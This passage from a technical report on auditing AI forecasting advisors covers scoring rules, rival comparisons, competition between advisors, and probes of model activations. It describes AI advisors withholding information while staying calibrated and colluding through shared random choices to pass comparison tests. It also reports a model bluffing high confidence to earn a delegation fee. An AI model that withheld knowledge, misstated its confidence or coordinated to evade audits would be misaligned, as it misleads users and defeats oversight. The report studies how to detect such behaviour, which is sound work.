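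Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test multiplies together the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened, and picks the expert with the larger product. This is the same as picking the expert with the lower total logarithmic loss. If a rival to the coarse market advisor announced the true probabilities of 5% and 95%, its advantage in total logarithmic loss would grow by an average of 0.224 nats a day. After 100 days, the rival's product would typically be billions of times larger, and it would be ahead in almost every run (own calculation).

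Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the test can reach any desired precision within a fixed time, even if the tester has no prior knowledge of the process. As Feinberg and Stewart describe the result, an uninformed expert is unlikely to win with any strategy unless its forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods.

That exception leaves room for an advisor that is vague on a few sensitive questions and truthful on the rest. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, find a similar limit. They call a test error-free if it never picks the wrong expert when one of them has the true probabilities. They prove that an error-free test must sometimes be inconclusive if neither expert rules out anything the other thinks possible. Their own test picks an expert only if the ratio of the two products grows without limit. If an advisor departs from the truth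 on 20 days and never again, the ratio stops changing after the twentieth, and the test stays inconclusive (own reasoning).

Feinberg and Stewart instead use cross-calibration, a test that two experts can't both pass if they keep disagreeing by a clear margin. They prove that a truthful expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant expert tested beside a truthful one fails for all but a small set of possible processes, though "small" here is a topological term that doesn't translate into a probability.

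Two ignorant experts, neither of them truthful, can't both pass a stricter version of the test, except on a small set of outcome sequences. But the stricter version also fails some truthful experts. The test sorts forecasts into intervals, and an expert whose correct probabilities approach the edge of an interval can end up with a frequency exactly on the edge, which counts as outside.

These results are about experts who don't know the true probabilities. An advisor that knows them but withholds them can lose in the same way, but only if someone else announces the missing information.

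Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that a tester who starts with their own beliefs about the process can usually tell an informed expert from an uninformed one, under general conditions on those beliefs. The test does reject informed experts when the tester quickly learns the true probabilities unaided, but that seems acceptable to an auditor because an expert adds little in such a case. The tester's own forecasts take the place of a second expert, much as a reference model does in section 6, so an auditor without a second expert may still be able to make a comparison (own reading).

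### Rivals that make the same mistakes

Adding rivals helps only if they have different information, and language models from different companies may not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Models share wrong answers substantially more often when they have the same developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. The link with accuracy is a problem for an auditor, because accurate rivals are the most useful ones. The authors caution that some wrong answers are closer to right than others, and more accurate models may choose those for good reason.

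In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on the forecasting site Metaculus between 2019 and 2025. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. He concludes that the three act as a single oracle with noise.

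That seems too strong. The outcome is part of every model's error, so unpredictable outcomes raise the correlation by themselves. If two forecasters always announce 50%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1. In the market example, if two honest rivals have feeds that go wrong independently, each on one day in nine at random, their errors have a correlation of 0.62 (own calculations). Spiro compares his 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but he takes that range from earlier research, and a fair comparison would need a human figure from the same questions.

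His figures also imply that the models complement each other. A plain average of the three forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.150, against 0.161 for the best single model (own calculation from his scores, biases and correlations). The useful number for an audit is the resolution that a rival's forecast adds to the advisor's (section 6), and a correlation of raw errors is a poor substitute for it.

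Even so, real overlap between models would weaken a comparison. Rivals trained on the same data have less evidence between them than the same number of rivals trained on different data. They are also easier to predict. An advisor built on the same base model as a rival might guess the rival's sealed forecast well enough to copy it (own reasoning).

Collusion weakens the comparison more than overlap does, but it requires the advisors to coordinate. Suppose two advisors both know yesterday's state and both announce 15% or 85% after mixing the days. If they choose which days to switch separately, they disagree on about a fifth of days. High happens on half of those days, not on 15% or 85% of them, so comparing the forecasts exposes both advisors, and combining them recovers 0.030 of the 0.08 withheld. If they switch the same days, say by using a shared list of random numbers, they always agree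 and each passes against the other (own calculations). Feinberg and Stewart's result for ignorant experts likewise depends on the assumption that the experts can't coordinate their random choices, because otherwise they could act as one and beat the test.

### Human rivals

People are the obvious source of forecasts that don't come from a language model. Spiro's data include the Metaculus community forecast, which combines the site's individual forecasts and gives recent ones more weight.

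| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions | Average forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 | +0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 | +0.071 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 | +0.140 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | 0.100 | |

The crowd is far ahead, but the comparison isn't fair. The models saw only each question's title and background, while the human forecasters could follow the news. The models may have had an advantage too, because their training data may have included some of the outcomes. Spiro therefore removed the 27% of questions on which all three models were both nearly certain and right, which leaves the 414. This also removes questions that the models could answer easily without having seen the outcome, so the scores in that column probably make them look worse than they are.

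The models are also old. Spiro reports that in Metaculus's own 2024 and 2025 tournaments, AI forecasters improved steadily but stayed behind the site's elite human forecasters. Neither comparison covers 2026 models, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a human crowd still beats a current advisor.

A crowd can be useful without scoring better than the advisor, as section 6 showed for a rival with a worse score. It matters more whether the people in it have evidence of their own. If they consult the advisor before forecasting, their forecasts partly repeat the advisor's and may lack the same information it left out.

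Spiro looked for this kind of influence on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community forecast tended to move towards the models' later answers. But it also moved towards the truth, and after he adjusted for that, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and uncertain (coefficient 0.023, 95% interval −0.027 to 0.073). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, who seem less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

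Human and AI forecasters may share blind spots even without copying. Before ChatGPT, the crowd was biased on much the same subjects as the models (a correlation of 0.87). Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The evidence is weak, because the comparison covers only five subject areas and the correlation falls to −0.28 for later questions.

An auditor who wants to compare the advisor with human forecasters should look for people with separate sources, such as local knowledge or professional contacts, and collect their forecasts before they see the advisor's forecast (this report's own reasoning).

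### Competition between advisors

So far this report has used rivals to measure what an advisor withholds. Rivals may also be advisors with interests of their own, and competition might lead them to disclose more. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when it would.

In their model, a user chooses an action $a$ whose payoff $u(a,y)$ depends on an unknown state $y$. Several AI advisors all have the same evidence about $y$. Advisor $i$ gets its own payoff $U_i(a,y)$ from the user's action. Each advisor commits in advance to a rule for what it will tell the user, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. The user knows the rules, questions the advisors and then acts. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

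The central assumption is that some weighted mix of the advisors' interests comes close to the user's. There must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

No single advisor needs to be well aligned. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which is partly aligned with good treatment but biased toward its sponsor's drugs. Each sponsor gains at the others' expense, so if every drug company sponsors a model, the biases cancel when averaged.

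Let $V$ be the payoff the user would get from a single advisor that shared the user's interests exactly. Collina and colleagues prove that the user gets at least $V - 2\varepsilon$ in every Nash equilibrium, that is, whenever no advisor can gain by changing only its own rule.

In the proof, any advisor could switch to the rule that the perfectly aligned advisor would use, and the user would then get at least $V$. No advisor gains from that switch in equilibrium, so the mix of their payoffs with weights $w_i$ is at least as high in equilibrium as it would be after the switch. The mix stays within $\varepsilon$ of the user's payoff, apart from the constant, so the user's equilibrium payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ below $V$.

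The argument requires the switch to have the same effect whichever advisor makes it. This condition holds if an aligned advisor could tell the user enough to find the best action. It also holds if the user tries out all the advisors and then consults only the best one, in which case the theorem needs no further condition on the evidence.

The advisors must react to each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, both of whom know whether the defendant is guilty. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's payoff is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so the assumption holds exactly. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor says nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right in two-thirds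 of cases, which is no better than convicting everyone (own calculation). A prosecutor who noticed what the defence was doing would gain by revealing the truth.

The experiments in the paper support the assumption only loosely. In one, Collina and colleagues used average human film ratings as the user's interests and made 100 "advisors" by rewording a single prompt to a language model. The best weighted mix had about 75% less squared error than the best single advisor, though a plain average did worse than that advisor. Rewording a prompt produces varied errors around one target, which is a much easier case than advisors from companies with commercial interests. The theorem also requires a bound on the largest error over all actions and states, or at least those that could arise, and a small average error doesn't guarantee one. In small simulated markets with up to six advisors, the user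 always got at least the guaranteed payoff, and adding a second advisor usually brought a clear gain.

The assumption looks doubtful for the market platform, which earns more when its users are unsure and keep searching. If its competitors make money the same way, every weighted mix of their interests contains the same bias, and adding more such competitors won't remove it (own reasoning).

The guarantee is also useful here only if it is tight. At the umbrella costs, the cautious user loses 0.025 a day with truthful forecasts and 0.050 with the coarse ones. The theorem rules out the coarse forecasts only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0125 (own calculation). Since the guarantee protects the user's payoff, an advisor could still withhold anything that wouldn't change what this user does.

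Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized. They assume that the user draws the correct conclusion from everything the advisors say, that all users want the same thing, and that the advisors reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games. They add that assuming fixed rules may suit future systems less well if those systems adapt as they go. A one-off game also leaves out repeated dealings, which could make collusion stable because advisors can punish one that discloses too much (own reasoning).

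The assumption that all advisors have the same evidence matters most for withholding. The proof works because any advisor could switch to full disclosure. If one advisor knows something the others don't, no competitor can win its users by revealing it, so the theorem doesn't cover an advisor that knows more than all its rivals.

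## Experiments in which the advisor's knowledge is known

Comparing an advisor with its rivals can't reveal information that only the advisor has. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the information themselves. If they tell an advisor each day whether the chance of High is 5% or 95%, they know that its best possible Brier score is 0.0475, and that a faulty feed isn't the reason when it announces 15% or 85%. This gives them the benchmark that was missing in section 5 and lets them measure how much of the supplied information reaches the user.

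### Mutual information

The usual measure is mutual information. If $X$ is the planted fact and $M$ is the advisor's report, it is

$$I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X \mid M),$$

where $H(X)$ is the Shannon entropy of the fact before anyone reads the report and $H(X \mid M)$ is the average entropy left afterwards. In the market example, the fact is whether today is a 5% day or a 95% day. The two kinds are equally common, so the entropy is 1 bit. A truthful report removes all of it. After the coarse advisor's report, one kind of day is still eight times as likely as the other, which leaves 0.503 bits, so the report carries 0.497 bits (own calculation).

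Mutual information ignores labels, so an advisor that writes 33% for every 5% day and 67% for every 95% day also transmits the full bit. Mutual information with the planted fact measures how much of the advisor's knowledge the report conveys. If we replace the planted fact with the outcome, it measures how much the report helps to predict what happens. It then equals the resolution under the logarithmic score, which is 0.270 nats, or 0.390 bits, for the coarse advisor (own calculation).

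### A model that earns a fee when the user trusts it

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a user who decides whether to delegate a task to an AI agent. A finished task is worth 1 to the user. The user always succeeds when doing it personally, but this takes effort valued at 0.50. Delegating costs a fee of 0.10, and the agent may fail. The user is therefore better off delegating when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

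The agent privately learns whether the task is easy (an 85% chance of success) or hard (a 15% chance), then reports one of those two numbers. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates the task, even if the agent fails.

The game has two rounds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of its tasks are easy) or not (20% are). The user sees how the agent performs only if they delegate the task, so an agent that reports 15% on a hard task loses the fee but avoids a failure on its record.

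Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user expected only truthful reports, they would attribute a failure after an 85% report to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. An agent with a hard task could then claim 85% and collect the fee without hurting its reputation. The calibration test in section 4 penalizes such exaggeration over a long record, but here the user sees at most one earlier outcome.

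They then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, the payoffs, and the user's current beliefs about its honesty and ability. Across the 3,999 valid responses, the model reported 85% on 98.3% of easy tasks and on 56.0% of hard ones.

The prompt also told the model that it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's report need not match its true probability, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore measures how a model acts when told to follow an incentive, and is weak evidence of how often a model would mislead users without such instructions.

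The model bluffed less than is optimal in theory. In the 16 combinations of beliefs where a strategic agent should always claim 85% because the current fee matters enough, the model did so on 71.6% of hard tasks. This is partly because it underestimated the chance that the user would accept a high report. When acceptance was certain, its stated estimates averaged about 68%. The bluffing rate on hard tasks also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions, so the headline figure of 56% is the lowest of the five.

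### Recoverable and destroyed information

How much harm this bluffing does and whether a better-informed user could avoid it both depend on how many tasks are hard. The table shows the share of the gains from honest delegation that two kinds of user lose (own calculations). It uses the first-round bluffing rates and assumes that every agent is strategic.

| Share of easy tasks | Chance of success after an 85% report | Loss if the user believes the report | Loss if the user knows the bluffing rates |
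|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 60% | 102% | 100% |
| 20% | 36% | 405% | 100% |

When 80% of tasks are easy, knowing about the bluffs doesn't help. A high report still means a 76% chance of success, so the informed and trusting users both delegate, and neither can tell which tasks are hard. When only 20% are easy, the informed user stops delegating. This avoids the losses of the trusting user, who ends up much worse off than with no agent, but it also gives up all the benefit an honest agent would have provided.

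Arghal and colleagues divide the trusting user's loss into two parts. "Information destruction" is the loss that the informed user still suffers, and "exploitation" is the trusting user's extra loss. Averaged over all the beliefs they tested, with honest agents mixed in, the trusting user loses 68% of the potential gains, and information destruction makes up 71% of that loss. This share is 59% when users think only a tenth of agents are honest and 95% when they think nine-tenths are.

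These percentages are only partly empirical, because the experiment measured only first-round reports. Arghal and colleagues assume that a strategic agent always claims 85% in the second and final round, where that is its best strategy. About two-thirds of the trusting user's loss comes from that round. For example, they put the loss from able strategic agents at 36%, but the measured first round alone gives 27% and the assumed second round gives 45% (own calculation).

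The same distinction appears in the Brier score. If half the tasks are easy and the agent is strategic, honest reports would have a Brier score of 0.1275. The model's reports score 0.269, worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Calibration error accounts for 0.050 of the increase, and a user could remove that error by reading "85%" as 60%. The other 0.091 is lost resolution, three-quarters of the resolution honest reports would have had (own calculations).

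The remaining quarter of the resolution is worth nothing to this user, because a high report means a 59.6% chance of success, just short of the 60% needed to justify delegating. A user with a cheaper alternative or a lower fee could profit from it. The share of resolution destroyed can therefore be quite different from the share of a particular user's gains destroyed.

Arghal and colleagues also computed the mutual information between task difficulty and the report. It ranged from 0.363 to 0.486 bits across the prompt versions, and the trusting user lost less when it was higher. These figures seem to cover a population in which many agents are honest. For the model's own first-round reports, with half the tasks easy, the mutual information is only about 0.22 bits out of a possible 1 (own calculation).

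### Real questions instead of stated probabilities

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions, once outside the game and once inside it, and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1. The answers outside the game show how confident the model is when nothing is at stake. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

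| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Share correct when confidence is at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Reports that are multiples of 10% | 10% | 94% |

The game made the reports more overconfident and less informative. The fourth row is the better evidence for the loss of information. If we sort the answers only by whether the stated confidence is at least 90%, the resolution falls from about 0.045 to about 0.015 (own calculation from rounded figures). In the game, the model also reported exactly 100% for 56% of its answers, which merges many cases it had separated when asked plainly. The third row doesn't prove that information was lost, because squeezing every confidence toward 100% in a one-to-one way would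 shrink the difference in that row without losing any.

The model answered each question afresh in the game and got more of them wrong than before. Arghal and colleagues varied the length of the prompt and the instructions on reasoning, but couldn't explain the drop in accuracy. Some of the information may therefore have been lost because the model did worse at mathematics or judged its answers less well in a long strategic prompt, rather than because of a choice about what to report.

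### Eight models that mostly tell the truth

The other experiment found far less destruction. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used a game that Crawford and Sobel introduced in 1982. A sender sees a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and writes a message. A receiver reads the message and picks a number, called the action. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount $b$, the bias. Messages are free and nobody can verify them. (The state is a quantity, such as the quality of a product, and not the probability of an event.)

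In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which interval contains the state, and each interval is wider than the one below it by $4b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. With a bias of 0.12, at most two intervals are possible, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, halfway between the two, and so is indifferent between the messages. Senders who see lower states prefer the lower action, and those who see higher states prefer the higher one. With more intervals, some senders would prefer to name a higher interval than the true one.

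Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models. They sorted the states and the decoded messages into 20 bins each, calculated the mutual information between them, and divided it by the entropy of the state bins. On this scale, 1 means complete disclosure and 0 means none. The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
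|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias, rather than becoming vague. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the bias, or can estimate it from a record of past states and messages, can subtract it. A perfectly constant shift would keep the information at 1, so either the messages must have been less regular at larger biases or the decoding lost some information. Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest hardly changed the results.

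Some of the models could produce the vague strategy when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the four others almost never did. It is unclear how many of them worked out the intervals. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the true intervals instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5, which had done well with the correct number, mostly complied with the impossible one.

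Vagueness would also have increased the models' expected loss. The receiver in this study is a statistical procedure that learns what each message means from the states that accompany it. With this receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 has an expected squared loss of 0.0144 if it reveals everything and 0.0496 if it uses the two intervals. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, the models were therefore honest in a setting where honesty was to their advantage.

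### An error in the decoder

The first analysis in this study had a decoding error that an auditor should know about. The decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from it to the state. This worked for messages like "0.52". Once the models started naming intervals, the decoder read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and fitted one line to both.

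With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder gave it a normalised mutual information of 0.170. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues wrote a decoder that treats each kind of message separately, the figure rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. They also searched the messages directly for correct intervals, which involves no fitting.

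Apart from sampling error, a decoder can only understate how much information a message contains about the state, because processing a message can't add any. If an auditor uses a decoder and measures low informativeness, the cause may therefore be a bad decoder (own reasoning). Numerical probabilities largely avoid this problem, but advisors often write in sentences.

### Why the two experiments differ

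| | Arghal and colleagues | Hasani Balyani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the advisor knows | An 85% or 15% chance of success | A number between 0 and 1 |
| What it may report | 85% or 15% | Any short message |
| What it gains from | Being chosen, even if it then fails | An action slightly above the true number |
| How the user responds | Delegates or doesn't | Picks a number, after learning what messages mean |
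| Models | One | Eight |
| Main distortion | Claims 85% on 56% of hard tasks | Adds its bias to the true number |

The report format explains some of the difference. An advisor that can report any number can exaggerate every case and still let readers tell the cases apart. If the market advisor added 4 percentage points to every forecast, it would announce 9% and 99%. Its calibration error would be 0.0016 and its resolution would stay at 0.2025 (own calculation). An agent limited to 85% and 15% can exaggerate only by giving some hard tasks the same label as the easy ones, and readers then cannot tell those tasks apart.

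But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the model in the mathematics experiment was free to report any confidence, yet it reported 100% for more than half its answers. The incentive seems important too. An agent that earns a fee only if the user delegates gains by making every hard task look good enough to delegate, and slightly exaggerating a 15% chance wouldn't achieve that. In the other game, the sender does best when the receiver's action is only slightly too high, so a small exaggeration seems natural, even though the receiver corrects for it.

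The prompts also differ, since only one study told the model that it was strategic and that its report need not be true. No model took part in both experiments, so we can't tell from the results how much each difference contributed. Running gpt-oss-120b in both games, and the other eight models in the delegation game with a free choice of numbers, would help to separate their effects.

### Planting and removing evidence

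Giving an advisor its exact chance of success simplifies the measurement, but a real forecaster has to work from evidence, which researchers can also supply. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a small forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, on questions about news events, with relevant articles in the prompt.

Removing one article at a time moved the model's stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs on the same prompt. A second test added one fabricated, misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model was swayed by the article and cited it on 81% of the questions, and was swayed without mentioning it on 2.5%.

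Sarfati and colleagues describe the silent cases as hidden influence. In those cases the forecast did respond to the evidence, so the fault is in the explanation. An auditor looking for withheld information needs the opposite case, in which the advisor has read decisive evidence and its forecast doesn't move.

An auditor could test for withholding by adding a true and decisive document to a random half of the cases and measuring how much the resolution rises. In the market example, forecasts made with yesterday's state in the file should reach a resolution of 0.2025. If they reach only 0.1225, the advisor either failed to use the fact or didn't pass it on. Asking the advisor about the document separately, with nothing at stake, would help distinguish these explanations (own reasoning). The document has to be genuine and its value known, since a forecaster may be right to ignore a dubious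 article.

### Models that know more than they state

A language model can also fail to express something it knows without having any motive to withhold it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They collected up to 1,000 different answers to each question by asking the model repeatedly, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up.

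Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer gets the higher score. An external score comes from what the model expresses, such as the probability that it would produce the answer, or that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They call knowledge hidden when the internal score ranks answers better than every external score they tried.

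The probe did better in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. One question for Gemma was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones. On about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it and gave it a probability below 1%.

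Nobody had given the models a reason to hide anything. Gekhman and colleagues attribute the gap between what the models knew and what they stated to limits in how models generate text. Asking a model whether an answer was true always revealed more of its knowledge than measuring how likely it was to produce that answer. An auditor who finds such a gap in an advisor should therefore first try asking in other ways.

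### Reading a forecast from the activations

Sarfati and colleagues used similar probes on forecasting models. Each model answered questions and gave its confidence in each answer. They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether an answer would turn out correct, then compared the probe's predictions with the model's confidence on new questions.

The table gives calibration error as an average absolute difference, as in section 3. The ranking score, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

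| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking score, stated | Ranking score, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The results for the three models have different interpretations. For the Eternis model, the probe is much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The ranking score depends only on the order of the confidences, so the model appears to report its confidence badly without hiding anything. When it stated a confidence of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and an auditor could correct that from its track record without seeing activations.

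For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also separates right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence does, so the activations seem to contain information that the stated confidence lacks. The probe reads the question and the model's written reasoning, which sometimes already contained a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding check left an advantage of 0.055, with an interval that includes zero.

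### Whether a probe gives a lower bound on withheld information

The ranking score isn't in the units of any proper score, but an auditor could treat the probe's reading as a rival's forecast and measure how much resolution it adds, as in section 6. If measured on new cases, the added resolution is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the useful information in the activations beyond the advisor's forecast, since another probe might find more. To treat it as a lower bound on withheld information, the auditor also has to assume that the advisor could have made the probe's forecast itself (own derivation).

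Training the probe on outcomes can make that assumption false. Suppose an advisor reads yesterday's state but has never learned that the market tends to stay as it is, so it honestly announces 50% every day. Its activations still record the state. A probe trained on past outcomes would soon use those activations to forecast 5% or 95%, adding 0.2025 of resolution (own calculation). The advisor withheld nothing, because the information that the market tends to stay as it is came from the probe's training data.

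To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, and kept the facts in the test questions out of the training data. A simple probe is also safer than a complicated one because it can do less inference of its own (own reasoning). Simple probes are not necessarily less accurate. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes gave better-calibrated estimates of correctness than small neural networks, averaged over five open models. Each probe had 600 training examples per subject, and the larger probes overfitted.

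Another upward bias arises if an auditor picks the best of hundreds of probes and reports its score on the same cases, because some of that probe's advantage would be luck. Sarfati and colleagues tried probes on all 36 layers of the Eternis model, with three ways of combining activations and at several points in the reasoning. For the GLM models, they chose the probes on one set of questions and tested them on another.

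A probe can also miss information that the advisor withholds, because the information may be in a form the probe can't detect or the advisor may not have worked out the forecast. An advisor that avoids looking closely at an awkward question could leave little for a probe to find, even if it could have forecast the event well (own reasoning). Finding nothing in the activations is therefore weak evidence that an advisor said all it could.

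Combining probes with incentives would give stronger evidence than using either alone. An auditor could ask an advisor the same questions with and without a stake in the answers. If the stated forecasts were less informative with a stake but the probe's reading stayed the same, poor training data or clumsy expression could hardly explain the difference, because both would affect the two conditions alike. The auditor would need to check that the probe works equally well with both prompts (own reasoning). Arghal and colleagues compared the two conditions without using a probe, and Sarfati and colleagues used probes on models that had no stake.

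### What the artificial settings leave out

None of these experiments reproduced the market advisor's strategy of staying calibrated while blurring its forecasts. The agent in the delegation game exaggerated instead. If half its tasks were easy, it would succeed at only 60% of the tasks for which it reported an 85% chance of success, and a calibration test would expose it within a few dozen delegated tasks (own calculation). The prompt didn't mention any such test, and the game ended after two rounds. The game therefore doesn't show whether a model facing a long audit would become honest or learn to pass it by being vague.

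The agent also had only two levels of confidence to choose from, and the senders in the other game had no reason to be vague. A fairer test of withholding would let the advisor report any probability, reward it more when the user stays unsure, and keep a record of its calibration throughout. The experimenters would plant the true probabilities, so they would know exactly how much resolution was lost. Varying the reward would show whether the advisor gets vaguer when vagueness is rewarded more, as the theory in section 4 predicts.

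Planted probabilities also make withholding easier than it would be in practice. An advisor that knows the planted probabilities can give the same forecast on 5% days and 95% days, in exactly the proportions that keep the forecast calibrated. A forecaster judging a merger or an election has to estimate the probability first, and errors in that estimate would make it harder to stay calibrated while withholding.

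## What happens when sharper forecasts are demanded or rewarded

Outside an experiment, the auditor doesn't know what the advisor knows, but can still try to change what it reports, either by rejecting forecasts that are too vague or by rewarding better ones more. To reject forecasts, the auditor has to recognise which ones are too vague. With rewards, if honesty earns more than withholding, the advisor reveals what it knows, and the auditor never has to work out how much that was.

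### A minimum resolution

The simplest demand is a minimum resolution. In the market example, the informed advisor can reach 0.2025, while the honest advisor with the faulty feed can reach only 0.1225. The table shows the effects of different minimums (own calculations).

| Minimum resolution | Honest advisor with the faulty feed | Vaguest forecasts the informed advisor can give | Resolution it can withhold |
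|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | passes | 18.4% or 81.6% | 0.1025 |
| 0.15 | fails | 11.3% or 88.7% | 0.0525 |
| 0.20 | fails | 5.3% or 94.7% | 0.0025 |
| 0.22 | fails | none, since it fails even if truthful | – |

With a minimum of 0.15, the honest advisor fails even though it has told everything it knows, while the informed advisor passes despite withholding a quarter of the resolution it could have had. The informed advisor can also choose which days to be vague about. It could tell the truth on 74% of days, announce 50% on the other 26%, and still reach 0.15 (own calculation). The minimum achieves very little if those 26% are the days that matter to the advisor.

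If the auditor sets the minimum for sharpness instead, the honest advisor has a reason to exaggerate. The advisor can raise the variance of its forecasts to 0.15 by announcing 11.3% and 88.7% when it believes 15% and 85%. This adds only 0.0014 of calibration error, less than the 0.0026 that a perfectly calibrated advisor would have by chance over 100 days (own calculation).

A bonus for sharpness has the same effect. Suppose the auditor pays by the Brier score and adds $k(p-0.5)^2$ for a forecast of $p$. An advisor that believes $q$ then does best by announcing

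$$p = 0.5 + \frac{q-0.5}{1-k},$$

or 0% or 100% if the formula goes past them. With $k = 0.2$, a belief of 70% becomes a forecast of 75%, and a belief of 5% becomes 0% (own calculation). The bonus is safe only if something else keeps the advisor calibrated, as the test does for Jain and Perchet's platform, whose reputation reward has this form.

The most defensible minimum is the level that the auditor's own reference model reaches using public information, because an honest advisor with the same information should be able to match it. As with the rivals in section 7, this minimum does not limit how much non-public information the advisor withholds.

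### Who chooses the questions

An advisor that chooses its own questions can look more skilled than it is (section 6), and it can raise its resolution by choosing easy ones. Suppose the coarse market advisor, with a resolution of 0.1225, also answers questions whose answers everyone knows, half of them yes and half no. Its answers to these have a resolution of 0.25. If they make up 22% of its record, its overall resolution reaches 0.15. At 63%, it reaches 0.2025, the same as the truthful advisor's on the market questions alone (own calculations).

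The auditor can stop this by choosing the questions, ideally by drawing them at random from the decisions users face. Generating enough questions is feasible. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The forecaster received only information from before a cut-off date, and a separate system settled each question using later evidence. Turtel and colleagues dropped questions without a clear answer, so even a set like this leaves out whatever news coverage doesn't include or resolve.

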